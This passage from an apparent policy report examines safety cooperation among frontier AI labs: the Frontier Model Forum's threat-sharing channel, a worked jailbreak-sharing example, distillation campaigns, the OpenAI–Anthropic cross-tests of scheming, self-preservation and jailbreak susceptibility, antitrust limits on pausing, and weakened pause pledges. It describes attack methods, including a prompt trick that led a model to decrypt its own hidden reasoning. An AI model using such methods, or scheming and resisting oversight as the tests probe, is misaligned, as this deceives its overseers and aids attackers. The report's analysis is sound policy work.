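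The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Its public descriptions mention no penalty for a company that misuses what it receives, and some information is hard to confine to one purpose. If a company warns the others that its new model can break into well-defended networks unaided, managers at rival companies learn what a competitor's model can do, even if they use the warning only to prepare their own safety tests.

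### How a jailbreak report could travel

The Forum has not described the exchange step by step, so the details of this example are invented, but they fit the published rules.

Suppose Company A's security team finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that makes its model help plan an attack on a hospital's computers. The team confirms that the agreement covers the jailbreak, as a vulnerability with serious consequences for public safety. Reporting is voluntary, so A then decides whether to share it. If it does, it removes customer data and anything that would reveal how it trained the model, then sends the other members the prompts, a description of the harmful answers and a method for spotting similar requests.

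Company B tries the prompts on its own model and gets harmful answers in 30 of 100 attempts. It trains the model to refuse variations of the request and adds a filter to detect them. In a second test, the jailbreak works in 2 of 100 attempts. B has fixed most of a problem it might otherwise have discovered only after an attack, and A has revealed nothing about its next product.

However, A had little direct reason to report the flaw. Suppose that each of the six members finds one flaw a year, that the finder loses 1 point in staff time and possible embarrassment by reporting it, and that each report is worth half a point to every other member. If all six report, each gains 2.5 points from the other five reports and loses 1, for a net gain of 1.5. A member that keeps quiet while the other five report gains the full 2.5. The advantage of keeping quiet equals the loss from reporting, so confidentiality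 and legal protection matter because they reduce that loss. They do not remove the temptation to keep quiet, and the other members would struggle to notice a silent company because they do not know what it has found.

### What the agreement leaves out

None of the three categories covers training plans, release dates or the amount of computing power a company intends to use. This keeps the exchange away from the most sensitive commercial subjects, where talks between competitors would also carry more legal risk. But a lab would want these facts to judge whether its rivals were rushing. If lab A reports a jailbreak, lab B learns that A looks for jailbreaks and is willing to admit to one, but not whether A will cut short testing of its next model.

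Less extreme harms also fall outside the agreement. Labs told the Partnership that safeguards for suicidal users can weaken over a long conversation, but that problem has no obvious connection to weapons or major cyberattacks. The Forum says it keeps the scope narrow so that it can bring together the teams that work on particular risks and send them information they can act on, without burying it in less useful reports.

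The Forum also separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse. The table applies its definitions to company A.

| Activity | When it happens | What company A does |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, often before any harm | Tells other developers about the jailbreak so that they can check their models |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria | Notifies a government body, usually because a law or agreement requires it |
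| Incident response | As soon as A identifies an incident | Contains the damage, fixes the cause and restores normal service |

The agreement creates a channel for sharing information, and each company remains responsible for its own response. According to Frontier Model Forum slides of the same title (2026), prepared for a NIST workshop in May, the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

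The Forum warns that companies would share less if telling a rival about a flaw automatically created a duty to report it to a regulator. That is plausible, particularly for near misses and early warnings that would not meet the legal definition of an incident. Keeping sharing separate from reporting also suits the companies, because six of them could know about a serious weakness while the government did not. The Forum's agreement does nothing to prevent this, so whether it happens depends on how well reporting laws work.

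### The first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests about biology or computer security that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

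These statements are encouraging but hard to assess because the exchange is confidential. The Forum has not said how many reports members sent, whether all six contributed, how quickly anyone fixed a flaw or which models became safer. Some secrecy is necessary, since a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Publishing a yearly count of reports and the typical time to a fix would reveal much less, and would at least show whether members used the channel regularly.

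The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. A company such as xAI could then take part without meeting the membership criteria. In May 2026 the Forum was still working on the expansion and described the exchange so far as a pilot among its six members. It was also exploring what it could share with governments.

In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a government alternative, a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security where AI companies could share information about threats with each other and with the government. In February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said there was no timeline for creating it, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank in Washington.

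### Cooperation against copying

The best-known use of the Forum's channel concerns adversarial distillation, training a model on the outputs of another company's model in violation of that company's terms of use. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. In the adversarial form, someone opens many accounts with a rival, sends a huge number of requests and trains a model on the answers.

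One company may see only part of such a campaign. If an operator spreads 3,000 accounts evenly across three labs, each lab sees 1,000 accounts that may look unrelated. When the labs compare payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests, they may find the same operator behind all of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, attributed several campaigns to particular Chinese labs, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. In the campaign attributed to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

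On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but a later case supports it.

In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, the record a model produces while working through a task, which OpenAI encrypts. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company stopped the campaign, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation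 attack* (2026).

OpenAI said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had passed information about the incident to groups including the Forum. This is the closest public match to the invented jailbreak case. OpenAI has not said when it told the Forum, and no other company has confirmed that it fixed its own model as a result. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but published no technical evidence for this.

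US security agencies made broader accusations the same month. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies spread their requests across providers to avoid detection. The agencies urged model developers, cloud companies and resellers of model access to compare what they see. The advisory also lists xAI's Grok as a target, so xAI, which had not joined the Forum, has some of the evidence. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not launch GPT-5 until August 2025.

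### Safety measure or commercial defence?

In June 2026, the Forum's director argued to Congress that distillation is a safety risk because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A foreign developer could use distillation to catch up faster and make its model available to hackers working for its government. If the developer released the model openly, criminals anywhere could use it without safeguards.

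The size of this danger is uncertain because, as the law and policy journal Just Security notes, outsiders cannot easily measure how much ability a model gains from a particular campaign. The gain probably varies with the ability being copied and the copier's skill.

The companies also have money at stake. FDD, which supports the cooperation, calls distillation a significant business risk because many leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free. The security agencies' advisory describes a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". The abilities the agencies say DeepSeek copied include creative writing and legal work, where an American lab's loss is mainly commercial. Chinese state media dismissed the April cooperation as a sign of American "anxiety over China’s rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

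Both explanations are probably right, because the same ability can be profitable and dangerous. Anthropic reported that the campaigns it found targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which customers pay for and which can also help with a cyberattack. But this cooperation is weak evidence of what the labs would do for safety alone, because each lab benefits commercially from catching copiers and none has to delay a product.

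Distillation is also hard to fit within the agreement's limits. Evidence about fraudulent accounts fits the "threats" category, but members may use what they receive only for safety and security, and a company that stops others from copying its model also protects its sales. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring such collaboration.

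### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open form of checking that they arranged between themselves. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. To make the tests possible, each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. The Claude models did very well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In a test designed to elicit false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements. In tests for scheming, or deceiving people to pursue a goal, o3 and Sonnet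 4 had the lowest rates.

Anthropic looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, readiness to help with misuse and abilities that could undermine human oversight, among other things, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned, meaning that none pursued goals its developers did not intend. o3 behaved best of OpenAI's four models. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, more readily helped with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported.

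The results do not give a fair ranking of the two companies. In one of OpenAI's tests, for example, OpenAI took prompts that people had written to attack particular models and replayed them to others. Claude may have scored well partly because nobody had searched for its own weak points. In one jailbreak test, Claude first appeared weaker than o3, but the two were about equal once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader.

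Still, in this exercise a competitor looked for problems and published what it found, whereas under the Forum's agreement a company chooses which of its own problems to disclose, and only other members see them. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings largely matched its existing research priorities, so the tests may have confirmed known problems more than they revealed new ones. The tests also came too late to affect the release of any model involved, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a few weeks before the results appeared.

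The companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. The Information reported in September 2026 that they and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement for more tests early that year. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The proposal covered only models already on sale, so it would not have let either company test the other's next model before its release.

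## Does competition law stop labs from cooperating on safety?

US antitrust law leaves room for most of the cooperation researchers have proposed, but is a serious obstacle to an agreement to pause. The central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Nearly every business contract restrains trade a little, so courts do not apply these words literally.

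A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of two labs that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. A court could treat this as ordinary price fixing, which is illegal per se.

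The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil antitrust cases, and the DOJ can also prosecute. State attorneys general, businesses and individual customers can sue too, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had made a $20-a-month subscription worth 10 percent less for six months. Each subscriber would have lost $12 and could collect $36, or $360 million in total for 10 million subscribers.

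### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that competing on price would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Labs that agreed to pause would argue, much as the engineers did, that companies competing too hard will build something dangerous. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says courts are unlikely to accept this argument. Congress decided when it passed the Sherman Act that competition produces better results, and the Court's ruling leaves little room for an industry to claim to be an exception.

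Safety can still help a lab's case if it makes the product better. For example, a shared test that helps customers choose a reliable model may improve competition, and a court could count that benefit under the rule of reason. Protecting people who never bought the product is harder to describe as a benefit to competition. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on such people, but a lab would have to go through years of litigation to find out.

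Courts also make exceptions to the per se rule when an industry could not offer its product without some agreement between competitors. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules before they can play each other. AI labs would have difficulty making this argument because they already sell models without having agreed when to stop developing them.

### The six forms of cooperation under US law

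The table applies Felstead's analysis to the six forms of cooperation. The details of an actual agreement could change any of these ratings.

| Form | Legal risk | Main reason | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Low | Each lab still makes its own decisions | A promise to limit products or prices |
| Common standards | Low to moderate | The rule of reason usually applies | A standard that shuts out smaller rivals |
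| Information sharing | Low to moderate | Warnings about flaws need not reveal business plans | Exchanging prices, costs or release dates |
| Pooled safety research | Low to moderate | Joint research can produce better products | A promise to limit what each lab develops or sells |
| Outside or mutual checking | Low to moderate | Test results need not bind anyone | Access to unreleased models, or a rule that one lab's failure stops another's work |
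| Conditional restraint | High | It resembles an agreement to restrict output | Firm commitments and penalties |

A safety standard can harm competition even if every company that adopts it is sincere. Suppose the large labs agree on a test that costs $5 million to run and persuade cloud companies to reject any model that has not passed it. The large labs could easily afford this, but the cost could keep a start-up out of the market. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures.

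When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been one reason. Testing an unreleased model could prevent more harm, but it would also show a competitor what the other company is about to sell. The companies had other reasons to keep unreleased models private, so their use of only released models is weak evidence that antitrust law deterred them.

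### Four ways to pause

In 2023, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for pausing. If lab A's new model failed a test for dangerous biological abilities, A would stop training it and would not release similar models. Labs B and C would receive a warning and pause their own work on similar models. A would then investigate the problem and add safeguards, and all three would resume when they met agreed safety thresholds.

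Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on which one the labs choose.

| Version | How it would work | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | High risk that a court would find it illegal per se |
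| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside tester | Easier to defend, but one lab's failure still stops another's work |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders labs to pause | No violation, because the labs are obeying the law |

As Felstead points out, the commitments, notices and checks that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Labs could reduce the legal risk by keeping their promises vague, but vague promises would give them little reason to trust each other.

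The legal risk also changes the payoffs in the two-lab example. Each lab earns 6 if both are careful and 3 if both go fast. If an agreement to be careful exposes each lab to an expected legal cost of 3, the labs are no better off than if both went fast, even if both keep the agreement. A higher legal cost would make the agreement worse for the labs than going fast.

OpenAI's Charter may raise a similar problem. Its promise to stop competing with a careful rival could be a unilateral decision, which Section 1 allows. But OpenAI also promises to assist the rival and to work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". The rival would presumably have to consent, so Felstead thinks the arrangement could become an agreement to restrict output. The risk is hypothetical until OpenAI makes such an agreement.

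European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but its main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, has a written exception. An agreement can qualify if it promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. It must also restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. According to a 2023 EU regulation that Felstead quotes, consumers can generally expect joint research to bring better products, quicker launches or lower prices. Pooled safety research fits this description fairly well, but a pause fits badly because it delays products. To justify a pause, labs would have to persuade regulators that consumers benefit from avoiding a disaster.

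### Why company lawyers are cautious

In 2000, the DOJ and FTC issued general guidelines for US companies on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policies and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal, according to Felstead.

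By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration. Several organisations, including the research group RAND, asked them to cover AI safety or security. The agencies still had not issued guidance on AI security when Schnabel and Crane discussed the problem later that year.

The absence of guidelines slows approval of cooperation but does not make cooperation illegal. Suppose an engineer at lab A finds a flaw that probably affects lab B's model too. The engineer wants to call lab B that afternoon, but lab A's lawyers want to know exactly what the two will discuss. Schnabel and Crane argue that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to give researchers general permission to contact their rivals, and that small start-ups have even less money for legal reviews.

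They also quote Meserole, the Forum's director, who told Congress that the Forum's members had been "fairly conservative" even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony is more specific than a general complaint about uncertainty, though he represents companies that want clearer rules.

Companies can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. These procedures often take months, so they could work for a permanent testing programme but not for a jailbreak that attackers may discover within a week. A favourable answer from either agency does not stop customers or states from suing.

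The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection in court. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. If the Act covered the slowdown in the subscription example, the most subscribers could collect would fall from $360 million to $120 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Companies must also notify the government to get full protection, and Schnabel and Crane say this process rarely suits fast, informal exchanges between researchers.

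### Proposed remedies

Agency guidance is the quickest remedy. Felstead has urged the DOJ and FTC to reissue their guidelines with explicit protection for safety research, and later argued that the agencies should also explain when a pause could qualify for the rule of reason. The DOJ could also invite labs to request business review letters instead of waiting for them to ask.

Companies once had similar worries about sharing cybersecurity information. In April 2014 the DOJ and FTC said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Some uncertainty remained because the statement did not bind private plaintiffs or states, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law that expressly protected such sharing. Schnabel and Crane conclude that AI companies need both guidance and legislation.

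Felstead offers Congress two options. One is to amend the joint research act to cover limits on output that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability in a model. The limits would have to be temporary, transparent and open to review. The other is to exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as the 2015 cybersecurity law did for cyber threats. A law requiring labs to stop at specified danger thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, but Felstead considers it the least likely remedy in the near term.

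U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill with a broader exemption in July 2026. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect information sharing and agreements to delay AI development or release. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by hostile states.

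Suppose labs A and B discover that their new models can break into the computers that run power grids. They agree to hold both models back for 60 days so that electricity companies can repair the flaws. Under the bill, A and B would first have to send the DOJ a written notice describing the risk and the planned delay, but they would not need its approval. If a customer later sued, the labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. "Exclusively" here still allows insubstantial other purposes.

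The DOJ could ask a court to stop the delay if the labs failed to prove this. It could also do so if it showed that the delay would probably increase overall risk, for example by leaving the electricity companies without a tool they needed to find the flaws.

Schnabel and Crane believe these safeguards make abuse very unlikely. They disclose that their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. The bill would keep the notices secret, so customers might not know that labs had agreed to delay a model. Secrecy may be sensible while the power grid is vulnerable, but it would make a commercially motivated delay harder to detect.

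The strict purpose test could also make the exemption less useful to honest companies. A lab that delays a dangerous model may save money on computing or sell its older model for longer. It would then have to convince a court that these benefits were not a substantial part of its purpose. Joint efforts against distillation would face the same problem. Company lawyers might therefore stay cautious even if the bill became law.

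### The request for an exemption

The issue became much more political in September 2026, when Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" in an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting this work (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Anthropic and OpenAI both have lawyers advising them on the same law, so either they saw the risk differently or they had different kinds of cooperation in mind.

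AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the exemption would help the leading labs keep competitors out.

Officials had already shown some suspicion of the idea. In April the DOJ's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted the United States to lead in AI without unlawful collaboration between companies (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Three days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) reported that he was giving a personal opinion and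 did not name Anthropic. His earlier vote to keep the collaboration guidelines suggests he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

Congress was divided, and Republicans disagreed among themselves. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. But his fellow Republicans Banks and Representative Bob Latta supported protection. Banks had co-sponsored the July bill, and Latta proposed similar protection in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The legislative record in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the separate Senate bill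 after its introduction on 23 July.

### Is the legal risk an excuse?

Some critics think the companies are exaggerating the antitrust obstacle for their own benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". An exemption could let the leading labs slow an expensive race while keeping their positions. It is also easier for them to blame antitrust law than to admit that they do not want to help a rival.

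Others accept that the companies are worried but think the law already allows enough cooperation. Miller, of the law firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer labs different degrees of protection and oversight. Miller says the debate over a waiver understates how much collective safety work is possible.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One said the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another cited the Professional Engineers ruling and warned that courts and agencies should not weigh harm to competition against unrelated benefits such as safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so their answers are better evidence of the range of legal opinion than of how common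 each view is.

The companies' argument is much stronger for a pause than for other forms of cooperation. Antitrust law does not stop a lab from publishing its test results, hiring an outside assessor or delaying its own model. The Forum's members have also exchanged warnings about flaws under legal safeguards. If a lab does little of this work, the likelier reasons are cost, secrecy and the fear of falling behind. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation, although they consider antitrust fears a central factor.

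### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers from Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok subscribers across the country. They object to a public agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

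The plaintiffs say the companies made this agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three responded favourably in public. According to Huamani, they claim that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. Their theory is that a subscription's value includes future improvements.

The plaintiffs would first have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement. The companies could say that each leader was only expressing an opinion, and courts have held that rivals do not break Section 1 merely by watching each other and acting alike. Same-day replies to a specific proposal are stronger evidence than similar behaviour alone, but a statement of support may still leave each company free to do as it likes. The plaintiffs would also need evidence of harm, which would be hard to find if the companies kept releasing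 better models at the usual pace.

Even a weak case can make companies more cautious, because their lawyers have to preserve records, answer the complaint and consider how a judge might read the company's next public statement. Federal guidance alone would not be enough, since these plaintiffs did not need the DOJ or FTC to agree with them in order to sue.

The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing among themselves on the pace of AI development. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could escape human control if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determine its safety. The plaintiffs do not oppose AI regulation, or even a request for an antitrust exemption. Section 1 would still allow any of the four companies to slow down alone, at the risk of falling behind.

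## Did these bodies reduce the pressure to race?

The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum probably did little to reduce the pressure to race. If either had eased it, labs would test models for longer before release, keep their safety rules when a rival moved first, and sometimes hold a model back because their rivals had agreed to do the same. No publicly known delay came from an agreement made through either body. Leading members of the Forum have also loosened earlier promises to pause, and some now let their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The evidence is better that the Forum helped companies write similar safety rules and warn each other about flaws, which may have made careful development a little easier.

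### The chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft and Google followed with chatbots in early 2023. All three companies belonged to the Partnership. OpenAI had helped write the joint advice on language models in June 2022, and Google and Microsoft had welcomed it.

None of this gave the companies much reason to wait. Neither the Partnership's publication norms nor the joint advice set a minimum testing period or named a result that should stop a launch. The Partnership published its guidance on deploying foundation models eleven months after ChatGPT came out. Membership of the Partnership also did not change the payoffs in the two-lab example, where a lab whose rival has already gone fast earns 1 by being careful and 3 by going fast too.

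The order of the launches is weaker evidence about testing. A company may release a product soon after its rival because the product was nearly ready, and the timing does not show which tests the company skipped. But in the Partnership's first seven years, the launches were the clearest occasion for a joint delay, and the best-known call for one, the open letter of March 2023, came from the Future of Life Institute rather than the Partnership.

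### Has testing become shorter?

In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. GPT-4 came out before the Forum existed, so if the reports are right, the change happened while OpenAI was a member.

Shorter testing isn't always worse, because an automated test can put thousands of questions to a model in the time a person needs for a few dozen. OpenAI said that month that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with slower checks by experts when the automated results left doubts. Other tests are hard to speed up, such as trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, and Anthropic's biological trials had this problem. A company in a hurry is therefore most likely to skip the slow tests, which often provide the most realistic evidence.

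Frequent testing can also leave less time for thorough testing. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the limit on how many months of model improvements could build up between full assessments from three to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. The longer interval may have produced better assessments, but it also let a model change more before the next one. The number of days or tests is only a rough measure of how carefully a lab tests, and there seems to be no public record of testing times that would allow a fair comparison between labs.

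### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The companies' own frameworks are better evidence of racing pressure, because three of them discuss it openly. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) states that if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for the same danger. It would first have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

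Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause soon after OpenAI published it. Its conditions don't let OpenAI simply copy a careless rival, but they could still let that rival's choices lower OpenAI's standard considerably. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a rival releases a similar model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might stop it from dropping that far, but that condition is weak if criminals can already get the same help from the rival's model.

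Google DeepMind (2025) similarly called security a "collective-action problem" in February 2025, because one company's protections do less good if others do not adopt them. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, repeats the September 2025 version's statement that certain safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

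That sentence only describes a problem, but a later passage can let Google do less. When Google decides whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe enough to release, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few safeguards, the added risk from Google's release "is likely low", according to the framework. For protecting model weights, it can be enough to match the security of similar models. OpenAI has to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival and announce the change, but this passage sets neither condition for Google. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed other parts of the update but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

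The argument from added risk is reasonable for one release, because a lab prevents little harm by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get elsewhere. The argument works badly when several labs use it at once. Labs A and B could each release a weakly protected model and call the added risk low because the other's model is available, although the danger would not exist if both had held back.

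### Anthropic's change of 2026

Anthropic's first policy, of 19 September 2023, was the strictest of these promises. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, made several testing rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

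Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore loosened its promise in anticipation of the problem.

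Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without some help from regulators.

Anthropic kept three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that help double the pace of AI progress.

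| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor at or near this level can make that argument for its own models | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
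| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Concerns about racing pressure center on close races in which at least one competitor is careless, but the table has no row for that case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case but does not promise one.

The second row is a demanding form of conditional restraint because it requires strong evidence about every close competitor. If there were four such competitors, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of providing that evidence, all four would do so only about 66 percent of the time. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The Forum's sharing agreement helps little because it leaves out training plans and release dates.

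The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. All four companies belong to the Forum, but membership did not stop them from weakening or dropping their pledges. The members may still have trusted one another, because the clauses apply to any rival, and the rival that worries a member most may be xAI or a Chinese lab, which the Forum can't reassure it about.

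### A delay without an agreement

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, though it did so alone. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there were early signs that another, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework.

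OpenAI gave its own safety concerns as the reason and did not mention any agreement with rivals. It estimated that one of the new precautions, monitoring, added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitored, and said that another, stronger security, had delayed its research. A lab facing the payoffs in the two-lab example would not have done this unless the danger to itself had changed those payoffs. The pause is good evidence that racing pressure can ease after a serious accident, at least for some weeks, but we can learn little from it about the Forum.

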